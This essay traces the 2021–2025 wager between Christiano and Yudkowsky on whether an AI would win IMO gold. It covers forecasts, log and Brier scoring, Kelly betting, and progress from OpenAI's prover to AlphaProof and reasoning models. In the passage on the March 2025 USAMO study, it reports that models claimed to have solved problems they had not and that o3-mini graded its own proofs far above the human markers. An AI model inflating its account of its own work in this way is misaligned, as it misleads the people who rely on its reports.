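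Christiano said he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points whatever happened. He suspected that people in his circle, who consistently gave higher estimates than he did, had also swayed him. For his new estimate, he said, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem.'" This matched the earlier Metaculus figure, though he did not cite Metaculus as a reason.

Christiano's review was quick, with a line or so on each paper, and he was guessing which problems would be hard for a machine that did not yet exist. The review gave him good reason to abandon 4%, because it corrected a mistake about the thresholds, but much less reason to choose 8% rather than, say, 6% or 12%. He had worried about years when four complete solutions would be enough for gold, but they were not enough at any of the wager's four contests.

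### The hardest problem

Christiano moved the 4% to a different event, an AI solving the hardest problem of any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, which he thought was closer to what he had meant all along. He was confident that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, would be very hard for machines. Among people, the ability to solve such problems goes with winning gold, but a machine could win gold without it, so he had to raise his forecast for gold.

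The forecast needed a definition of the "hardest" problem. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing each paper, but he thought it better to commit to a rule. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Both exceptions steer the forecast away from problems a machine might solve mechanically.

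He also proposed two side bets. If an AI won gold, he gave it only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, while he thought Yudkowsky might expect it to jump right past human level. If an AI solved three or more problems, he was 50% confident that it would use one of a fairly narrow class of algorithms. These bets would have tested the disagreement about sudden jumps more directly than a gold medal, but neither became part of the wager.

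### The post of February 2022

The forecasts stayed in the comments until OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* appeared on 2 February 2022. It described a theorem prover in which a language model suggests proof steps in Lean. The developers added each new proof the system found to the training data so that the model could attempt harder statements. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal problems at the level of school olympiads, up from the previous best of 29.3%. It also solved two problems adapted from the IMO. OpenAI said the system was "still very far from best-student performance", but hoped it would encourage work towards the IMO Grand Challenge.

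Christiano wrote *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in honour of this announcement. He wanted to state the predictions clearly, give both of them a last chance to change their numbers, and say in advance how he would react to the outcome. He listed his own probabilities as less than 8% for gold and less than 4% for the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky's as more than 16% for gold. He did not plan to change his own figures again, but Yudkowsky could revise his over the next few weeks.

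In the same post, Christiano put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at about 20%, though he warned that he had not really thought about this figure. He considered a lesser medal two and a half times as likely as gold, which shows how much harder he expected gold to be.

### Was the ratio right?

Christiano had estimated that an AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader told him this ratio was too high and another told him it was too low.

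One was the former IMO silver medallist who had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics. Many people consider that contest a harder version of the IMO, and many of its problem selectors also select problems for the IMO. This reader thought gold was the much easier target. In the reader's example of a typical paper, the first day has combinatorics, number theory and geometry, in that order, and the second has geometry, algebra and combinatorics. A program that only does geometry earns 14 points, and another that can do the easy combinatorics problem brings the total to 21. The AI then needs just one of the two medium problems to reach 28, or both if the contestants found them easy and the threshold is higher.

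None of this requires progress on the hard combinatorics problem at the end. AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for programming competitions, had recently done well, and the reader gave AI more than a 50% chance of solving the easy combinatorics problems by 2024. In 2015, for example, the five easiest problems were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics and two equations of types that might suit a machine. A collection of specialised programs might score 35 points on that paper and still be far from solving problem 6. The reader thought the two probabilities could be comparable only if the wager was restricted to general problem-solvers.

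Christiano found this "quite plausible". He agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning gold, but he thought the gap was smaller. In a year like 2015, solving the easy problems might be enough for gold, but he expected that in most years it would not be.

The other reader would have bet that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold. The jury has no special reason to choose problems that are hard for machines. Problem 3 of 2005, the inequality with a possible one-line formal proof, would have counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule if problem 6 had been geometry. The jury might also choose a problem without realising that it was almost a special case of a theorem already in Lean's library.

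Christiano put the second risk below 1%, but had more difficulty with the first. He guessed that a three-variable inequality had a 2–3% chance of being the designated problem in any one year, or roughly 10% over four years. He gave a machine a 50% chance of solving it if somebody made a serious effort. Multiplying these gives about 5%, which exceeds his 4% forecast even without counting other ways to succeed. The calculation assumes a serious effort, so it does not strictly contradict his forecast, but it makes the 4% look too low.

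Christiano suggested several better ways to define the "hardest" problem. The rule could rank certain kinds of inequality and equation lower, or favour combinatorics more strongly. Or someone who did not yet know how any machine had performed could pick the problem that looked hardest for one. He adopted none of these, but might ask to reword the definition if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on the hardest problem. Otherwise he was willing to lose credit if an AI solved an easy problem that the rule had labelled "hardest", though he would regard that as a technicality.

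Another commenter asked whether a machine that could solve the hardest problem could also solve the rest, which would make gold the more interesting bet. Christiano replied that problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical even for people, and that two others may happen to be easy. He thought that with four attempts, the chance of gold depended mostly on whether one of the papers was quite easy. He could imagine a team winning bronze one year, then silver or gold the next depending on luck, and trying again if it won silver.

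The first two readers disagreed about the ratio, but each gave a reason to think that one of his two forecasts was too low.

### Who held the unusual view?

Another commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%, without any inside knowledge of current projects. Someone else offered 30%, on the intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. Christiano guessed, without being sure, that opinion in the wider world was more divided and that most AI academics would side with him.

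Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view, with his own forecast closer to 50%. As things stood, Yudkowsky could gain credit at his expense for a number that many specialists might have considered cautious.

Christiano also encouraged Yudkowsky to go higher. He thought Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two if an AI won gold. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should publicly state a higher probability first, so that Christiano would gain correspondingly more if no AI won. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about the post and then announced that he was treating the prediction as "16% flat", which turned the minimum Yudkowsky had given in November into an exact forecast for scoring.

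## What was at stake, and how much could the result prove?

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credibility as forecasters, which would affect how much weight people gave their later claims about AI. In November 2021, Christiano had written that he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's predictions proved about as good as his own where they disagreed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he wrote that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, and that he himself would get an eighth of a bit if none did. Even one bit is modest evidence, and before the contests neither man could expect to gain more than about a twentieth of a bit on average.

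### What a bit of credit measures

Suppose an observer trusts the two forecasters equally before the result. Afterwards, the observer can use Bayes' rule to revise that trust by multiplying the earlier odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2, so the odds move from even to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.92/0.84, so the odds move to about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

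A bit of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two. Yudkowsky (2016) explains the unit in *Bayes' rule* with a traveller who does not know whether Andrew or Betty is coming to the airport. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car, so a blue car is one bit of evidence for Andrew. The driver honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do, so that is two bits for Betty. The car is already there when the traveller arrives, which is twice as likely with Betty, so that is one more bit for her. The total is two bits for Betty, or odds of 4 to 1. A gold medal would be one bit of evidence about the two forecasters, the same amount that the car's colour gives about the driver.

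The logarithm of 0.92/0.84 to base 2 is 0.13, which Christiano rounded to an eighth. He could gain much less than Yudkowsky because both men thought gold unlikely, so neither would be surprised if no AI won. He would have needed almost eight such wagers, all without a gold, to gain what Yudkowsky could from one. Christiano had done a similar calculation in November, when his own figure was 4% and he supposed Yudkowsky's might be 12%. With eight bets like that, Christiano could gain a factor of two if all of them went his way, and Yudkowsky could gain a factor of about 1.5 if just one went Yudkowsky's way. Christiano described such updates as "slow going" and said a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

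### A weak test

The expected gain shows how much the wager was likely to reveal. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, so his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If 8% was right, Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. The better forecaster would therefore need 20 to 25 independent wagers like this one to expect a lead of one bit, and around a hundred to expect odds of 20 to 1 in his favour.

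The wager would have been a stronger test if the forecasts had been further apart. Christiano mentioned the case in which he gives an event a probability of one third and Yudkowsky gives it two thirds. Yudkowsky still gains one bit if the event happens, but Christiano also gains one bit if it doesn't. Whoever is right can expect to gain a third of a bit, about seven times what the actual wager offered Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky had raised his own forecast to 32%, he would have gained two bits from a gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits without one.

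The two men had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make surprising predictions, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". In the comments, Yudkowsky stressed that he had already named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, but Christiano did not expect that to become common either.

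Christiano offered a bet that put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but this was another bet that Yudkowsky could hardly win before the world ended. Christiano also doubted that any single bet could settle the argument, writing, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

### How good were the forecasts themselves?

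A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters but does not show whether either did well. Scoring rules can measure that, but a badly chosen rule can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives the example of a light that flashes red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. A player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and receives the amount he put on the one that comes up. If he divides it according to the true frequencies, he gets 44 cents on average. If he puts the whole dollar on red, he averages 60. Under a "proper" scoring rule, he would do best by reporting his real probabilities.

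Two common rules have this property, and *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In his essay, Yudkowsky prefers the logarithm because a series of predictions then earns the same total whether they are scored separately or together. This is convenient for a wager over four Olympiads. If no AI won at any of them, a single probability for all four failures would earn the same score as matching year-by-year forecasts.

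| Outcome and score | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% | Someone at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: log score in bits (nearer 0 is better) | −3.64 | −2.64 | −1.00 |
| Gold: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.846 | 0.706 | 0.250 |
| No gold: log score in bits | −0.12 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| No gold: Brier score | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.250 |

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would score better than Christiano under both rules, but both men would do much worse than somebody who had said 50%. At 16%, Yudkowsky thought an AI was about five times as likely to fail as to succeed, so he would not have predicted the gold. The reader who offered 30% in the comments would have beaten them both, with a log score of −1.74.

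These scores are weak evidence of a forecaster's general skill. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes the Brier score as a measure of the accuracy of a set of predictions, and this set contained only one prediction. If Christiano gave 8% to many unrelated events and his probabilities were sound, about one in twelve of them would happen. A single gold could not show whether he was a poor forecaster or this was one of those events.

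### The wager in play money

The reader who opened the Manifold market checked Christiano's arithmetic by treating credibility as play money, with each man's balance representing the weight his opinion deserves. Each man starts with 1,000 units. For Yudkowsky to have twice Christiano's weight after a gold, Christiano must stake 333 units, which would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. The reader chose odds of 9 to 1 as a rough midpoint between the two forecasts, so Yudkowsky stakes 37. If no AI wins gold, Christiano finishes with 1,037 units and Yudkowsky with 963, a ratio of about 1.08 to 1.

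This is slightly below 1.095, which is 0.92 divided by 0.84, because odds of 9 to 1 are only approximately right. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives a way to find the exact odds. It proves that when people who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets, bet against each other, the market settles on the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. For two men with equal balances and forecasts of 8% and 16%, that average is 12%, which corresponds to odds of 7.33 to 1.

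The Kelly criterion also determines the stakes. Someone whose probability *p* for an event is higher than the market's *m* should stake a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of his wealth on it. For Yudkowsky this is 0.04/0.88 of his wealth, or 45 units. If *p* is lower than *m*, he should stake (*m* − *p*)/*m* against it, which for Christiano is 0.04/0.12, or 333 units. A gold again leaves them with 1,333 and 667. Without one, they finish with 955 and 1,045, and the ratio is now the correct 1.095 to 1.

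As Beygelzimer and colleagues show, the bet multiplies each person's wealth by the probability he gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the market gave. For any pair of forecasts, Bayes' rule adjusts an observer's trust in each person by the same factor. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky's balance is multiplied by 0.16/0.12 and Christiano's by 0.08/0.12. Christiano was therefore risking a third of his credibility for a very likely gain of less than a twentieth.

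### How far should observers move?

In the original version of his post, Christiano turned the bit into advice on combining expert opinions. People who had been giving him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight without one. If Yudkowsky said 60% on some later question and Christiano said 30%, an observer would settle on 45% with equal weights and 50% with the weights for a gold.

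One commenter thought this far too strong. He would move by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 without one, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. That would take the observer in my example from 45% only to 45.4%. The commenter also wanted to use more detail than a yes or no, so that a gold in 2022, for example, would count more in Yudkowsky's favor than one in 2025, though the wager treated them alike.

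Christiano replied that his numbers were correct for experts whose opinions people were really combining by this rule, or who were betting their credit by the Kelly criterion. But he gave several reasons for a smaller adjustment, including that people already had other evidence about him and Yudkowsky, and the result of the wager was not independent of it. In the airport example, the traveller can add up the bits only because the car's colour, the honking and the early arrival are independent. But an observer who had already given Yudkowsky credit for expecting surprises in AI should not count a gold medal as entirely new evidence.

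He also pointed out that the wager compared what each of them had come up with in a few hours, but people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He did not think either of them had particularly careful views on the Olympiad. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote, agreeing that it was unreasonable as a prescription. He still endorsed the rule in general and left the one bit in place.

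The commenter did not derive the figure of 1.05, but it implies that Christiano would stake about 24 units in the play-money version rather than 333, or 7% of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount bets like a full Kelly bettor whose probability lies between his own and the market's. Here those in-between probabilities would be 12.3% for Yudkowsky and 11.7% for Christiano. So a factor of 1.05 would be right if the two men's carefully worked-out forecasts differed by less than one percentage point.

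This seems plausible given how they chose their numbers. Yudkowsky had doubled somebody else's forecast, and Christiano had gone from about 1% to 8% during one discussion. The deadline moved by a year in between, but his estimate still changed by far more than the factor of two that separated his final number from Yudkowsky's. I think the commenter was right that a gold should have little effect on how much people trust either man in general, even though one bit is the correct score for the two numbers.

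### Right for the wrong reasons

The wager scored only the probabilities, not the reasons for them, so even a carefully considered forecast could do well when the model behind it was wrong. Someone who expected a gradual takeoff might have given gold a probability of 30% because they thought companies would spend much more on theorem proving. A gold would then have earned that person more credit than Yudkowsky, although their view of AI was much closer to Christiano's. One commenter said they would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, "but I think for different reasons than him".

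In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) discusses a similar problem with forecasts that change over time. Suppose one model's forecast starts at 70% and later drops to 30%, while another gives 30% from the start. The second model may have found the better answer sooner, or it may have been lucky while the first responded correctly to new information. Beuoy proposes having the models bet against each other at each update and treating each model's share of the money as the probability that it is the correct one.

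In his example, Bob gives the home team in a basketball game an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50%. His share of the money falls from 50% to 45% before anyone knows who will win, because he has moved to the estimate Alice already had. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have compared forecasts this way after each Olympiad. But both forecasts in the wager were now fixed, so neither could earn credit from it for responding better to the news between 2022 and 2025.

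### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also said he thought a gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI could come sooner. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He gave these figures loosely, with words like "perhaps" and "maybe".

Converting the probabilities to odds gives the likelihood ratios. The probability of transformative AI by 2040 rises from 25% to 40%, so the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3. The probability of hard takeoff rises from 30% to 50%, so the odds increase from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. Christiano was therefore treating a gold as slightly stronger evidence about takeoff than about which forecaster to trust.

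The second ratio and Christiano's 8% forecast together imply that he put the chance of a gold by 2025 at about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming (0.08 × 0.5/0.3) and about 6% otherwise (0.08 × 0.5/0.7). So he would not have expected a gold by the deadline even in the world that Yudkowsky feared. By the same arithmetic, four Olympiads without a gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

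Christiano said a gold would change his view on takeoff because it would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit the speed of progress, rather than the slow, smooth improvement that comes from building larger models. A capability might then be within reach for some time and appear suddenly once a good team decides to pursue it. He also thought he had a clear enough picture of the future that a gold should surprise him. If he was wrong about that, he should be less confident in his forecasts generally, which would give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict.

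But Christiano regarded the wager as mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He listed several matters on which a gold would tell him little:

- **Deep facts about intelligence.** He and Yudkowsky seemed optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- **Extrapolating trends.** Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- **Smooth progress in crowded fields.** Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there would not contradict his view.
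- **Heavy investment in economically important areas before AI transforms the world.** Theorem proving had relatively little economic impact.

This list covers much of what the two men had argued about in 2021, including the generalisation about crowded fields on which Christiano had based his case for a gradual takeoff, so it is hard to see why a gold should take him all the way from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff. The two positions are compatible if a hard takeoff could begin in a neglected field, as Yudkowsky had suggested, but Christiano did not explain how he got from one to the other.

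He also said he would update in the same direction, but somewhat less, if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. He gave no figures for this case. Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by making his own forecast for the hardest problem, for which Christiano's forecast was 4%. Without one, he would get the same one bit whether or not the winning AI could solve it.

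## How did AI mathematics and the odds change between 2022 and July 2025?

When Christiano wrote up the wager in February 2022, the best theorem provers could solve an occasional olympiad problem. By July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems working together had come within one point of a gold medal. The odds on the Manifold market rose to 69% after that result and to 85% or more the following winter. Then they fell to 45% three days before the 2025 contest, although AI systems were still getting better at mathematics.

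### Provers that learn from their own proofs

The language model in OpenAI's prover of February 2022 had 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yudkowsky had imagined somebody making a model of about that size a hundred times larger. The prover set its record on *MiniF2F* (2021), a benchmark of 488 formal statements from the IMO, two easier American contests (the AMC and the AIME), and school and undergraduate courses.

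OpenAI gave two reasons why the methods that had worked for Go would not transfer directly to mathematics. First, a Go program chooses from a finite list of legal moves, but a prover has infinitely many possible steps, because it may have to write down something new, such as a number that satisfies a condition. Second, a Go program can play against itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover may face a statement far too hard for it and learn nothing from failing.

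The developers dealt with the first problem by letting the language model suggest the steps. For the second, they collected statements of varying difficulty so that the prover could learn from the easier ones before attempting the harder ones. People had to supply these statements. In November 2022, Meta announced that its own prover had solved ten IMO problems, but these came from many past exams. No developer reported a medal-level score at the Olympiads of 2022 or 2023.

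Language models that worked in ordinary prose were improving faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei to forecast the best AI score in July 2025 on MATH, the set of competition problems that Cotra had suggested for a bet. Wei, who later led the OpenAI team that reached gold, forecast 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Google's Minerva model reached about 50% in June 2022. MATH checks only the final answer, so a high score did not show that a model could write a proof.

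### Other forecasts from 2022

Christiano's post drew traders to Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Soon after the market opened, a commenter under the post reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was two and a half times Yudkowsky's forecast. But if one person could move the price by 18 points, the price was weak evidence of what people in general believed.

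The price later drifted lower. In a comment that seems to date from 2023, a trader said it was at 31% and was betting that it should be lower still. The trader preferred the figures on another market, Manifold's *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold*, which gave 24% for 2024 and 2025 together. Others were more confident, including a user of the online forum LessWrong who in early 2023 bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026.

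The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, produced a more careful set of forecasts. Its 169 participants included specialists in the subjects under discussion and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave an AI gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%.

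| Forecaster | When | Chance of an AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Metaculus (open-source AI only) | November 2021 | about 8% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 2022 | 30% |
| Manifold, after the early bet | 2022 | 40% |

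Christiano's probability was therefore close to the experts', and Yudkowsky's was about twice as high. The superforecasters were further from Christiano than he was from Yudkowsky. If an AI won gold, they would score 1.8 bits below Christiano and 2.8 below Yudkowsky, while Christiano would score one bit below Yudkowsky. The superforecasters also had at least half a year more information than the two men, including Minerva's score if they had noticed it.

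The superforecasters also gave lower odds than the domain experts on other AI questions in the tournament. On the MATH benchmark, the experts gave a 21.4% chance to the score that AI reached, and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Averaged over the Olympiad and three benchmarks, the figures were 24.6% and 9.7%. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' low figure for the Olympiad was therefore a mistake about AI, not a sign of a general lack of skill.

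Christiano and Yudkowsky had hoped that a short-term forecast would help people decide whose picture of the future to trust. In its much larger sample, the institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their views on long-term dangers, including those from AI, and found correlations close to zero.

### One point short of gold

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system that solves only geometry problems. Its program applies fixed rules to a figure and derives every fact it can, such as which angles are equal. If this does not produce the required conclusion, a language model suggests adding something to the figure, such as a new point or line, and the program tries again. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9.

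For the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2, with AlphaProof, which handled everything except geometry. Using a method taken from AlphaZero, AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. Google DeepMind used another language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof far more practice material than people could have written.

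AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. The geometry proof took 19 seconds, but some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days. People also had to translate the contest problems into Lean, because the developers did not rely on their automatic translator for them.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest possible value of a certain number. A trader suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof part of the solution, because the Lean theorem that Google DeepMind published already contained the answer, 2. Timothy Gowers, who had helped evaluate the solutions, explained that nobody had given AlphaProof the statement to prove. It had generated several hundred candidate answers, ruled many out with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list. The published theorem was the version it had proved.

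AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad, problems 3 and 5. Epoch AI thought the system had been a little unlucky. According to a well-regarded rating of problem difficulty, eight of the last ten Olympiads had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two that were at least as hard as problem 5. The system might have won gold if problem 5 had been replaced by an easier one.

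Christiano had expected a theorem prover to do better on geometry and other fairly mechanical problems than on hard combinatorics. In a comment on Manifold, he wrote that this matched what happened in 2024 well, and estimated that solving the more mechanical problems would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile of what I expected", which means it was faster than he had thought likely.

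The market price rose sharply. A website published the news too early and then retracted its article. Manifold shows a 20-point rise beside a trader's comment about the article, and a 30-point rise beside a comment that opens with "It's over" and links to the official announcement. Soon afterwards the price was 69%. If that was the right probability, Yudkowsky could now expect to gain about 0.65 bits from the wager (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13), compared with only 0.05 in 2022, even on his own forecast.

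### Reasoning models

Two months later, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by giving them problems, checking the answers and reinforcing the working that led to correct ones. The trained models tend to do better with more time to think. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

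A trader on Manifold took this as a sign that a language model might not need specialised mathematical training, only more time on hard problems. Another replied that time was why the price was still only about 70%. In the autumn of 2024, one trader offered to bet 10,000 units of play money on failure at 72%, and another offered to bet the same amount on success at 70%.

The time limit was essential to the wager because, as a trader on Manifold pointed out, a program that lists every theorem that follows from the axioms would eventually solve all six problems. AlphaProof was much less crude than that, but it had still taken many times longer than contestants are allowed. Traders also worried that the 2025 exam might contain the wrong mix of problems, and that Google DeepMind might not pay for another attempt.

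OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024. By mid-January, a Manifold trader had commented on "the jump to 85%", which seemed to them a huge change from a year earlier. The jump probably happened within about three weeks of the o3 announcement, because the comment appeared before another trader linked to a paper from early January.

Traders disagreed about whether o3 justified such a large rise. One pointed out on Manifold that AlphaProof had caused the original jump and that there had been no news of it since July. Another answered that o3 added a second possible route to gold that did not depend on further progress from AlphaProof. Someone else objected that o1 and o3 still had trouble writing rigorous proofs. One optimist called the outcome "overdetermined" and expected a couple of companies to win gold.

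The price on Manifold may have peaked in February 2025, when Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGeometry 2. According to the paper, the system could solve 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, more than an average gold medallist. Around that time, traders successfully placed buy orders with limits of up to 91%. A limit is the most a buyer will pay, so the price may not have reached 91%, but the orders suggest that it peaked somewhat above 85%. Some traders first took the paper as evidence of further progress, but one of them then realised that it described the system from July 2024.

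Forecasts on Metaculus had moved in the same direction. In 2021, the median date for an open-source AI to win gold was 2039. By the end of February 2025, it was April 2026. Forecasters still put a quarter of the probability before 4 February 2025, which had already passed without a gold, so some of the 284 forecasts were probably out of date. The median for another Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, was November 2025, but only 15 people had answered. The open-source question remained unresolved even after OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold, and in October 2025 its median was June 2026.

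### The proof test of March 2025

AIME scores could not show whether reasoning models were ready for the Olympiad, because every AIME answer is a whole number and only the answer is graded. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether models could write proofs, using the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and comparable difficulty. They began within hours of the 2025 problems being released, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

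Each model attempted all six problems four times. Four former olympiad contestants marked the proofs out of 7, and two of them independently marked each problem. Before marking, they agreed on a marking scheme for every problem and practised on three problems from the previous year. For most models, the markers did not know which one had written a proof.

Seven of the eleven models that Petrov and colleagues eventually tested averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42. OpenAI's o1-pro, at a cost of $228, scored 1.2. Of the 168 solutions these seven models produced, only one attempt at problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3 earned full marks.

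The graders most often found faulty logic. Some models declared an essential step "trivial" and skipped it, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and assumed it always held. Petrov and colleagues traced some errors to training on problems with short answers, which tends to make models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asks for a proof. On problem 5, which asks for all whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, but then got the form of the answer wrong and boxed only the number 2.

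The models almost always claimed to have solved a problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. The models were also bad at marking. Even with the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave itself an average of 19.5 points for its own proofs, while human graders gave it 0.9. This helps explain why proofs were harder to learn than short answers. A developer can check a numerical answer automatically, but a model trained on o3-mini's marks would learn to write proofs that o3-mini marks highly, whether or not they are correct.

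Scores improved within weeks as Petrov and colleagues added newly released models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1. A version of DeepSeek-R1 from late May scored 12.6, more than six times the original version's score. But it earned 12.3 of those points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest of each day, and the other leading models also got nearly all their points there. Two complete solutions at the IMO earn 14 points, less than half of what gold would require in 2025.

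Google then claimed 49% on the USAMO for Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spends longer on a problem and was not yet available to the public. Epoch AI noted that Deep Think had solved problem 2, a medium-difficulty problem similar to one AlphaProof had solved the year before. The best reported score had roughly doubled in about two months but was still well below the usual standard for gold.

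### Why the price fell before the contest

These results gave traders a good reason to doubt that a language model would win gold in July, but they do not explain the whole fall. One observer later recalled that the price began to drop quickly after the USAMO. But a Manifold comment from between early April and late May, after Petrov and colleagues first published their results, still showed 82%. Most of the fall to 45% therefore came later, while Google was reporting better scores.

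That spring, people betting against a gold mainly cited AlphaProof's weaknesses. One trader wrote on Manifold that AlphaProof could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with problem 6 in 2024, and had taken days rather than the hours the rules allowed. The same trader had even less faith in o3, which did badly at olympiads. An optimist suggested that OpenAI might spend a million dollars on computing power for its next model, but another trader expected that model to fail on many kinds of problem however much OpenAI spent.

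Google DeepMind's silence probably mattered more as July approached. Epoch AI was surprised that the company had not entered AlphaProof in the USAMO or the Putnam, the leading American contest for university students. It thought Google DeepMind might have stopped investing in AlphaProof, or found further progress too expensive or impossible. In January, traders could expect an announcement at any time in the next six months, but by July there was almost no time left. Christiano had also said on Manifold by mid-January that he would judge the wager on the 2025 Olympiad alone, so he would not count a late success on the 2024 problems.

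The rules could also lower the price. Traders were betting on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky would acknowledge a success, which is slightly different from whether an AI could win gold. In the spring, one trader noticed that this market's odds differed from those of others on the same Olympiad and asked for clearer terms. By 12 July, Christiano had posted a long list of conditions on Manifold. He would hold a system to the contest's time limit, and if its developers would not say how long it had taken, he might assume it had taken too long. This was a serious risk because an AI attempt in 2024 had taken three days.

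The price kept falling after 12 July. The same observer recalled odds of about 50% a week before the result and about 26% just before it, and attributed the fall to the lack of any news that a company was trying. If this is right, much of the fall reflected doubt that a company would attempt the contest and report the result, rather than less confidence in AI's ability.

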